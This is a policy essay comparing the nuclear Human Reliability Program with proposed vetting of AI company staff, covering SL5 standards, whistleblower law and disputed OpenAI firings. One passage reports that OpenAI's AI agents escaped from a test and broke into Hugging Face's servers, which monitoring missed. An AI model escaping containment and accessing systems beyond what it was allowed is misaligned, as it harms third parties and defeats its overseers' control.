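In March 2011 a panel of nine psychiatric and forensic experts argued that the Army could have stopped Ivins. Federal judge Royce Lamberth had authorized the panel to examine Ivins's mental health and look for lessons that might prevent another attack. The panel had access to his psychiatric records and the FBI's investigative files.

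The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reported that the panel found the FBI's case persuasive and concluded that Ivins's history of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. The Arizona Daily Star reported that he had told mental health professionals he had committed "criminal break-ins". He did not disclose his mental illness on medical forms, and The Washington Times (2011) reported that the panel found officials had failed to follow up on his troubling behavior. Good Morning America's *Report 2001 anthrax attacks preventable* quoted the panel as writing that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record". The panel concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented".

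This argument can hold even though future attackers are rare, because a narrow criterion can keep the number of mistakes small. The panel was saying that officials should have read one man's file and acted on specific things he had done, not that they should run a vague test on thousands of people and suspect whoever reacted. Suppose that 10,000 biologists include one future attacker, and that only 50 of them, including the attacker, have a record as alarming as Ivins's. Barring all 50 from working with the most dangerous pathogens would prevent the attack. The other 49 would wrongly lose their access, but they could still do other research. Many people would accept that trade, and it is far better than the 1,598 false alarms in the polygraph example.

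The calculation depends on the future attacker being among the 50. The Ivins case cannot establish this, and the next attacker may have an unremarkable file. The panel studied a man whom the FBI had already identified, so it knew which entries in his file to look for. It did not count scientists with similar histories who never hurt anyone. It also did not try to derive a profile of a bioterrorist, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no panel member believed that one exists.

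The claim that the attacks were preventable also depends on the FBI having identified the right man. A National Research Council committee concluded in February 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. The committee did not review the psychological evidence, so its conclusion does not test the panel's findings. The panel's chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had consulted on the original investigation and suggested the study himself, according to emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a critical blog post. He was therefore already familiar with the case, though that does not make the findings wrong. If Ivins was innocent, the records might still show that he should not have been working with anthrax, but barring him would not have saved the five people who died.

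The panel's remedy would also work less well once biologists knew about it. Much of the most alarming information about Ivins came from what he told the people treating him. If biologists knew that their employers would read such records, some would tell their therapists less or avoid treatment, as many pilots do.

### Rules for the most dangerous pathogens

In 2012 federal regulators adopted a narrower version of reliability screening for access to "Tier 1" agents, which have the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. The rules, in 42 CFR § 73.11, required laboratories to assess people's suitability before giving them access to these agents and to keep assessing it afterwards. Laboratories also had to set up procedures for staff to report incidents or conditions, involving themselves or colleagues, that could affect a person's ability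 to work safely or protect the agents.

The rules let laboratories choose most of their screening methods. A university could design checks that its scientists would accept, which fits the advisory board's preference for local leadership. Part 712, by contrast, prescribes the yearly interview, the written tests and the steps for contesting a revocation. Local control also has a disadvantage for dissenters, because a biologist who accuses her laboratory of careless containment may have the same institution decide whether she is suitable to stay.

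## What vetting AI company staff face and what is proposed

No US official appears to have publicly proposed a Human Reliability Program (HRP) for the staff of AI companies. As of early December 2026, the government's published plan for vetting them is a four-word option in a presidential memorandum. People outside government have proposed much more, but most of it resembles a security clearance rather than HRP.

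### An offer to willing companies

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and improving security at data centers.

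A company can therefore decline a partnership, or accept one that leaves out vetting. The memorandum does not mention psychological evaluations, drug tests, reports on colleagues or appeals, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Department of Energy could draw on its long experience running HRP, but the memorandum does not require it to. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole plan.

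The 120 days ended on October 3. Neither the agencies nor the companies appear to have announced a vetting partnership since then. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the NSA has been discreet about similar work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in a voluntary program for testing AI models, but that its deputy director did not name the participating companies.

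The government may also lack the right people. Two days after the deadline, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the main civilian cybersecurity agency was absent from the administration's latest AI security project.

### The June letter to Anthropic

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department showed that the government could cut AI researchers off from their work without vetting anyone. On June 12, its export control office told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Export law generally counts anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident as a foreign person.

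Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and stopped its own foreign employees from using them, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models, and it could send another company a similar letter about a future one.

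The letter applied an old US export rule to a new product. Under this rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Defense contractors and chipmakers have worked with the rule for decades, but they mostly had to control access to stored files, whereas an AI company's researchers use the model itself all day.

Companies had reason to worry about losing foreign staff before the letter arrived. The Information reported that officials had floated barring foreign employees at US AI companies from the most advanced models, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would have affected a smaller share, because the estimate includes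 naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad. Even so, few companies could easily have replaced the people they lost.

This problem has never arisen in HRP because the government normally gives Q clearances only to citizens. Officials also remove people from HRP based on judgments about their health or conduct, which employees can dispute. Anthropic's foreign employees had no such judgment to dispute because nobody had accused them of anything.

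### Vetting by level of access

Just Security argues that companies should vet people individually so that the government has less reason to exclude whole nationalities. It recommends technology control plans, which other industries use to specify who may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. The depth of the vetting would depend on how much harm an employee could do.

For most staff, the company would check only immigration status and government lists of restricted people. Employees who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, would also face a review of their ties to certain countries, covering regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business or financial interests. The strictest vetting would apply to the few people who could copy a model's weights (the numbers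 that make up the trained model) or disable its safeguards. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting under criteria adapted from SEAD-4, the government's guidelines for granting security clearances.

The article names three SEAD-4 factors: foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. SEAD-4 also covers psychological conditions, drinking, drug use and personal conduct. A company that adopted all of SEAD-4 would make many of the same judgments as HRP officials, possibly without a psychologist's help.

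Companies would also log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce. One advantage of logging is that it applies to everyone equally. But the log of a researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior will be full of alarming requests, so anyone reading it needs to know what her job was.

California law is an obstacle to some of this. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in the state, where an employer that commissions an outside background investigation of an employee must disclose its nature and scope, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves.

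Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs. Lyons's concern is reasonable because a real spy would learn a lot from reading the file. But an innocent employee also relies on the copy of the report to find out that an investigator has confused her with someone else. HRP handles the same difficulty by giving the employee a letter with reasons and withholding only what the law exempts. The article does not propose an equivalent for AI staff.

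Some employees would lose access even if they passed vetting. The rules on military technology include a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, and a company cannot always predict whether a model's answer will contain such technology. According to the article, companies may have to keep some employees out of certain weapons-related tests. That would leave fewer people able to notice that a model had become dangerous.

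### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025 to prepare AI companies for attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft that March in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that the research organization RAND published in 2024. The draft is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and it aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

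Every position would fall into one of five sensitivity levels. All employees would complete a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire for government clearances. The company would check the answers only against sources a private company can lawfully use. At the top two levels, interviewers would also question the employee and her references about her character and reliability. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring raised a concern or the employee moved to a more sensitive job.

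Monitoring would also increase with access. At the two lowest levels, the company would periodically check criminal records and audit accounts. At the highest level, it would intensively monitor what people do on the most restricted systems. From the third level up, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth level would also require them to give notice of travel, and the fifth would add restrictions that continue after they leave the company. When "risk indicators emerge", the company could suspend a person's access.

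The draft's sections on personnel describe no way to appeal. They leave the criteria for decisions, and unspecified "operational safeguards", to a separate framework document. Those safeguards could include an appeal, but a company that followed only the standard would not have to offer one.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two options. In one, the government investigates employees and decides on their access, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. In the other, companies do the screening at all five levels themselves, ideally with information from the government.

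Partly because vetting is limited, the draft relies heavily on measures that do not require anyone to judge an employee's character. Two authorized people must be present in the most sensitive areas at all times, and two must approve critical operations on the models. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it hard to copy the weights even if other defenses failed. Part 712 takes a similar approach in principle, since a site must consider tighter controls before it nominates a position for HRP. However, biologists showed little support for a two-person rule, and AI researchers would probably dislike the draft's ban on interactive coding in the areas that hold the weights.

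The draft thanks Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, among others, for their contributions, but states that a mention does not imply endorsement. The draft does not bind any company.

Other specialists also want more vetting, but they do not all put it first. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists personnel security among five needs for a national program. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, calls for vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI. But vetting is not among the ten areas those experts rated most important. Better sharing of threat information came second, and special hardware to protect model weights came eighth.

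### Discontent as a warning sign

The SL5 draft builds on a general catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It repeats NIST's explanation that some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers". NIST therefore considers personnel records especially important for deciding whom to monitor more closely. Of all the proposals, this passage comes closest to HRP's list of warning signs, which includes hostility toward fellow workers or authority.

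NIST is probably right that many thieves were unhappy at work before they stole. But unhappy employees are far more common than thieves, so nearly everyone given extra scrutiny for being unhappy would be innocent, as are nearly all employees who fail a screening polygraph. Some of those scrutinized might be unhappy because the company had ignored a safety problem.

NIST's text is milder than Part 712 in that it recommends closer monitoring rather than removal. It also warns that using personnel records could raise serious privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. The SL5 draft goes further by allowing the company to suspend access, and leaves the threshold for acting to the separate framework.

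An older post on an online forum, *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, has the same problem more obviously. It recommends screening new hires for "dark personality traits", such as emotional coldness, and monitoring employees for "dissatisfaction", money troubles and signs of substance abuse. It also recommends that companies create clear whistleblowing rules and answer junior employees' worries about confidentiality agreements.

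Each recommendation is defensible on its own, but the two can conflict because anyone who reports her employer is likely to be dissatisfied with it. The whistleblowing rules would have to stop the security team from treating a report, or the anger that comes with it, as a warning sign. Part 712 also lacks such a clause. The post has no official standing, but a company could easily make the same mistake if its lawyers wrote the whistleblowing policy and its security staff wrote the monitoring policy.

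### What companies do now

It is unclear how much of this the leading AI companies already do. Just Security says that every company whose foreign employees might access controlled information should have a control plan, but not which companies have one. The SL5 draft describes some of its requirements as "significant departures from current day standard practice", though that may refer mainly to its demands for special buildings and chips. Neither work explains how companies investigate leaks or, in particular, what a company does when it looks for the source of a leak and finds someone who has lawfully written to a regulator.

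The White House accord of September 2026 may eventually make some of this clearer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) ends its summary of the terms with "police yourselves". The signers have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

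The control standards are due on January 31, 2027, and it is not yet clear whether they will cover staff vetting. They easily could, because a rule about who may handle a model's weights is an internal control. But an auditor could examine a model's safety thoroughly without asking how the company treats employees who criticize it.

### How the proposals compare with HRP

| Part of HRP | NSPM-11 | Just Security proposal | SL5 draft |
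|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological evaluation every year | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though SEAD-4 covers psychological conditions | None specified; interviews about character at the top two levels |
| Yearly report by the supervisor | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None specified, but personnel records can guide monitoring |
| Duty to report colleagues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None specified; staff report their own foreign contacts from the third level up |
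| Random drug and alcohol tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None specified |
| Hearing after revocation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None specified; safeguards left to a separate document |

The proposals for AI staff leave out most of HRP's distinctive parts because they address a different danger. HRP is meant to prevent theft and sabotage, but also accidents caused by an honest technician who is drunk or ill. The proposals are mainly meant to stop people from stealing a model or passing technology to another country. They therefore use the clearance system's questionnaire, criteria and continuous vetting, and cover health and temperament much less.

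That difference removes some of the ways a manager could punish a critic. Under these proposals, no supervisor would have to sign a yearly statement about her, and nobody could send her to a company psychologist under a standing program. But the proposals also leave out HRP's hearing. That hearing favors the department, but an employee who gets one can see most of the case against her and question witnesses.

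An employee's chances of challenging a vetting decision would depend on who made it. If the company ran the vetting itself, it would have trouble invoking the Egan rule in California, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Gonzales applies. The employee would still need a law giving her the right to sue.

If the government vetted an employee and granted her a real clearance, she could use the clearance system's appeals, but a court would probably not review the outcome. She could be worse off if an agency only advised the company than if either had vetted her alone. The company and the agency could each say the other was responsible for the decision, and she might never see the reasons.

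## Whether a similar regime would deter AI staff from disclosures

Staff at AI companies have warned about safety in open letters, complaints to regulators and public resignations, and OpenAI has dismissed several people who had raised concerns. None of those dismissals appears to have involved a reliability program like HRP. But they suggest that staff already risk their jobs by speaking up, and a new program would deter people only if it added to that risk.

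### Exit agreements and public resignations

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent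 organization. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* includes the full letter.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that in July whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission they had filed a complaint accusing the company of using illegally restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agreements might be stifling lawful disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). Unlike exit agreements, which put pressure on people who are leaving, a reliability review would put pressure on people who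 want to stay.

The best-known critics of AI companies in 2026 spoke out as they resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigor of nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI said it keeps improving its safety measures.

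Neither resignation shows whether Coxon or Robinson would have felt safe saying the same things while still employed. Some people have spoken publicly and stayed in their jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than being the only person in a meeting who objects to a release.

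### Three disputed sets of dismissals

At least three times, OpenAI has dismissed people who had raised concerns, citing their conduct or a security breach as the reason. Each time, it denied that the concerns were the cause.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, gave its board a memo warning that the company was not protecting its models well enough from Chinese espionage. By his account, relayed in thezvi's commentary newsletter *OpenAI #8*, the human resources office gave him an official warning for sharing the memo and called his worry racist and unconstructive. Before OpenAI fired him in 2024, interviewers asked him about his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and said it had not fired him for raising his concerns with the board.

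In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive who, in the preceding weeks, had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation. An outsider would find it just as hard to rule out retaliation.

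The best-documented case is from October 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine it. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

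OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three fired safety researchers handled sensitive information, but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to later reports, the company had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) also reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, and that the firings followed the arrest of an engineer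 accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied giving *The Information* material for an article on OpenAI models that are harder to monitor. Wang said the company had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had discussed his outside work with board members and senior executives. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said he considered that communication his job.

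No independent body appears to have determined who is right. A company that suspects a leak has good reason to ask about disappearing messages, since they destroy evidence of whether one occurred. But people who work on security also use them routinely, and the reason Wang says she was given is unrelated to Signal. The posts about safety are weak evidence of a motive, because hundreds of colleagues had also taken a public position. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders but had not criticized the company.

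Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to answer questions by November 13, including whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The company does not appear to have published a reply.

### What the law protects

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids companies that train the largest models to retaliate against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before a model is released, an employee can rarely be confident that it poses such a danger. The second ground is often easier to meet, because SB 53 requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who reports that managers skipped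 a test promised in the framework is reporting a violation.

SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A model evaluator should qualify, but Coxon, who worked on the initial training of models, might not have. Employees must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not cover disclosures to journalists or to outside groups such as METR and Redwood. California's older whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every job, but only when they report lawbreaking.

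The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law was broken, and reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Employers could not make workers sign these rights away. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to widen the proposals before them, and does not appear to have passed it since. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Coxon's resignation also prompted senators to negotiate a broader AI safety bill.

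AI companies with federal contracts are also subject to § 4712, the contractor statute under which Sandra Black got her job back at Savannah River. It excludes disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies, so it might not protect an employee whose concern arose from a project for the National Security Agency. A Senate bill to expand protections for contractors' employees was on the House floor schedule on November 30, according to Newsroom America.

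None of these laws mentions access to a model or a reliability review, and no published ruling appears to address either, so the table gives the likely answers.

| Law | Would losing model access count as reprisal? | Would a failed reliability review count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Probably, if the employee needs the model to do her job | Probably not alone, if nothing follows from it |
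| Labor Code § 1102.5 (in force) | The same | The same |
| § 4712 (in force for contractors) | Probably, as discrimination short of dismissal | Uncertain |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably, since it covers suspensions and other changes to the terms of a job | Possibly, if the employer used the review as a threat |

The California answers rest on *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), in which the state's supreme court asked whether an employer's acts, taken together, had materially affected the terms of someone's employment. Losing access to the model could meet that test, because an evaluator can do little of the job without it. A bad review with no further consequences would be harder to sue over, though it could count as one act in a series.

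SB 53 divides the burden of proof between employee and company in the same way as Part 708. Because of the Egan rule, its protection would be much weaker if a federal agency revoked an employee's access.

### A hypothetical: the evaluator who shouted

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI company in California tells her supervisor three times that her team has not finished testing whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. The company promised this test in its published framework, and the release is two weeks away. After she shouts the third time, the supervisor reports her for hostility to authority, and the company suspends her access to the model pending review.

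If HRP's rules applied to an AI company, with the company treated as a weapons contractor and its model as nuclear material, a supervisor could remove an employee from work on the model without anyone else's agreement. The supervisor could cite hostility toward authority, which is one of the program's warning signs. The employee would get written notice within days, and the company could not cut her pay just because of the removal.

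An HRP management official would then investigate and might refer her to a psychologist. They would be the first people other than her supervisor to assess her, but both might work for the company, and neither would have to find out whether the testing was finished. If the official reinstated her, she would receive written reasons. Otherwise she might wait months for a decision.

She would see a judge from outside the company only after a revocation, and she would struggle to overturn it because she did shout. By then the public might have been using the model for months. She could separately file a reprisal complaint under Part 708.

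Now suppose the company runs its own scheme based on the SL5 draft standard, which leaves the safeguards to a separate document. Depending on how careful the company is, that document might provide for written reasons, a second decision maker and an appeal, or it could let the supervisor's report decide the matter. SB 53 requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, but that channel would do little for her because her supervisor already knows she objected.

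The evaluator's position in court would be much better than an HRP participant's. The Egan rule should not protect a private company's own decision. Her job is to evaluate risk, she is allowed to disclose concerns to her supervisor, and the skipped test is a violation she can cite. The company would have to prove that it would have suspended an evaluator who shouted about something else. SB 53 also lets her ask a judge for a temporary order, probably her only chance of a decision before the release. If she had signed an arbitration agreement, though, a private arbitrator might hear the rest of the case.

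She would therefore have more procedural protections within HRP, but better rights outside the program under the private scheme. Neither system would require anyone to decide whether the model was ready.

Companies want the power to suspend people so that they can act quickly on a serious threat. If she had also threatened to post the model's weights online, the company would be right to cut off her access that afternoon and investigate afterward.

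### Would staff keep quiet?

The main reason to expect a deterrent effect is that a company can punish someone with a suspension at little risk to itself. When OpenAI fired three researchers, it faced press coverage, a public letter and questions from Congress. A company that suspends someone "pending review" has no departure to explain, and the employee has a reason not to complain because she hopes to get her access back. Managers who would never risk a public firing might be willing to suspend someone.

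A similar regime would probably deter AI staff more from repeating an objection than from raising it the first time. An evaluator can politely raise a problem once without looking hostile, but she starts to look difficult when she persists. If her supervisor's description of her temper goes into a security file, she may decide that she has done enough. The company could then receive as many first warnings as before but not hear the repeated objections that would have stopped a release.

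This argument is based on incentives, and nobody appears to have measured the effect at an AI company. The surveys of nuclear workers do not separate HRP participants from their colleagues. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made people at OpenAI afraid to speak, but they are parties to the dispute and did not say how many people were afraid.

Vetting could make it safer for staff to raise concerns if it came with permission to disclose them. Much of what worries an AI researcher is a trade secret, and some of it could help an attacker, so she can lawfully tell few people. A vetted employee could have standing permission to talk to a named official or an outside evaluator who had passed the same checks. Korbak might have benefited from such permission in writing. But the protection would come from the permission rather than the vetting. A company could grant it without judging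 anyone's temperament, while HRP judges people every year and gives them no special channel for disclosures. A company could also withdraw the permission from the employee who used it most.

Another reply is that published criteria are safer than informal suspicion. The OpenAI dispute supports this in part. Korbak and colleagues complained that employees were "left guessing where the line is" and asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. They wanted rules about conduct, such as which documents an employee may share and with whom. HRP's warning signs are vaguer, so an employee who reads them learns little about how to stay out of trouble. Clear criteria would reduce fear only if they were narrower than the suspicions they replaced.

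Even a narrow program could cover a large share of a company's potential whistleblowers, because early warnings tend to come from a small group. Defenders could also say that such a program, like Just Security's strictest level of vetting, would affect few people and spare most staff the fear of a review. But if it also covered the people who test unreleased models, it could include nearly everyone able to say that a model was dangerous.

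### Where AI work differs

A nuclear technician who reports a failing vault alarm can usually prove it, which makes it hard to dismiss her report as a psychological symptom. An AI researcher often reports a judgment about what a model might do, and well-informed colleagues may disagree, so her supervisor can sincerely think she is being obsessive. A program that treats persistence as a warning sign would therefore produce more mistakes in AI than in nuclear work, even among managers who meant no harm.

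Some AI warnings can be checked, however. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reported that when OpenAI later replayed the incident, new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A reviewer could have learned something useful by investigating the employees' claim, without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

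An AI company's interests also differ from the Department of Energy's. The company may lose customers to a rival if it delays a release, and the people who judge an objector's reliability may own stock that her objection could make less valuable. The Department does not earn more by putting a weapon into service a month early, though its contractors have schedules and fees to protect.

AI researchers can change jobs more easily than most weapons workers, which should make them harder to intimidate. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both companies. But an employee who leaves can no longer see what happens inside the company, and any confidentiality agreement she signed still applies. Unvested stock and work visas also make it harder for many people to leave. A shared vetting system would make changing jobs harder still if other companies could see a researcher's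 failed review. Companies could avoid this by sharing only findings of proven misconduct, not suspensions or open reviews.

### Which safeguards would help

The easiest safeguard would be for a company to add a clause that Part 712 lacks, stating that a lawful safety report is never a sign of unreliability, however often the employee repeats it. The clause should also cover the manner of the report, because a manager who wants to punish an objector will usually cite her tone. Shouting at a supervisor about a skipped test would not count against her reliability, but threats, sabotage and leaks still would. The company could deal with rudeness through ordinary discipline. The definition of a lawful report should be wider than SB 53's and include contact with company-approved outside evaluators.

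Such a clause would not stop a manager from finding another reason, so a manager named in a complaint should also not write the review or decide its outcome. If this rule also covered reports made to a manager, it could have kept Leslie Smith's manager at Y-12 from writing her checklist after she reported hazards to him. The reviewer could still ask him for specific facts and check them with her coworkers. Some employees would file complaints just to avoid being reviewed by a strict manager, but the company would lose little by having someone else do the review. The rule would be harder to apply when an employee objects to a release that the chief executive wants, since everyone above the employee reports to the chief executive.

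Most proposals for AI staff include no psychological evaluation, and a company that adds none avoids the risk of a biased one. A company that does use one should hire an outside clinician, limit the question to a specific impairment and let the employee see what her managers submitted. Independence alone is not enough, because an outside psychologist who reads only a hostile supervisor's account may repeat it. Smith's psychologist worked within the plant's program and still sided with her.

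Paying employees during a suspension is simple and fair, and the pay should include stock that vests in the meantime. Otherwise, a company could delay a review past a vesting date and cost the employee more than her salary. But a large AI company can easily afford to pay one evaluator to stay home during a launch, so paid suspension does more to protect her income than her influence over the launch.

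An outside appeal would do more if it were fast. The reviewer should be able to see confidential material, examine the supervisor's motive and restore access, and the company should have to justify the suspension. In the hypothetical case, a decision after three months would come too late to affect the release. A company could set a limit of ten working days. The evaluator's access could stay suspended during the appeal, so a short appeal would add little security risk. Separately, a technical expert who does not report to the supervisor could answer her objection before the launch. The expert's answer is more urgent than the appeal because the model's safety matters more to the public than whether the evaluator was rude.

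The appeal should also cover dismissals on security grounds. Otherwise, a manager could avoid every safeguard in the reliability program by firing the person instead. OpenAI dismissed its three researchers without such a program, and the contractor at Y-12 used ordinary discipline against Smith after HRP had cleared her.

Published statistics could reveal a pattern that no single appeal would. Suppose that AI companies together vet 1,000 people, 100 of whom raised a safety concern in the past year. The companies suspend 20 people, including 8 of those 100:

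Suspension rate among people who raised a concern: 8 ÷ 100 = 8 percent

Suspension rate among everyone else: 12 ÷ 900 = 1.3 percent

People who raised concerns would be six times as likely to lose access. That difference would justify having an outsider read the eight files, but it would not prove reprisal, because someone in a long dispute with her managers may be more likely both to report a problem and to break a rule. Companies would need to pool their figures, since a single suspension in a team of thirty would identify the person. They would also need to count concerns that staff raised informally with a supervisor. Most objections to a release begin that way, and few companies are likely to record them.
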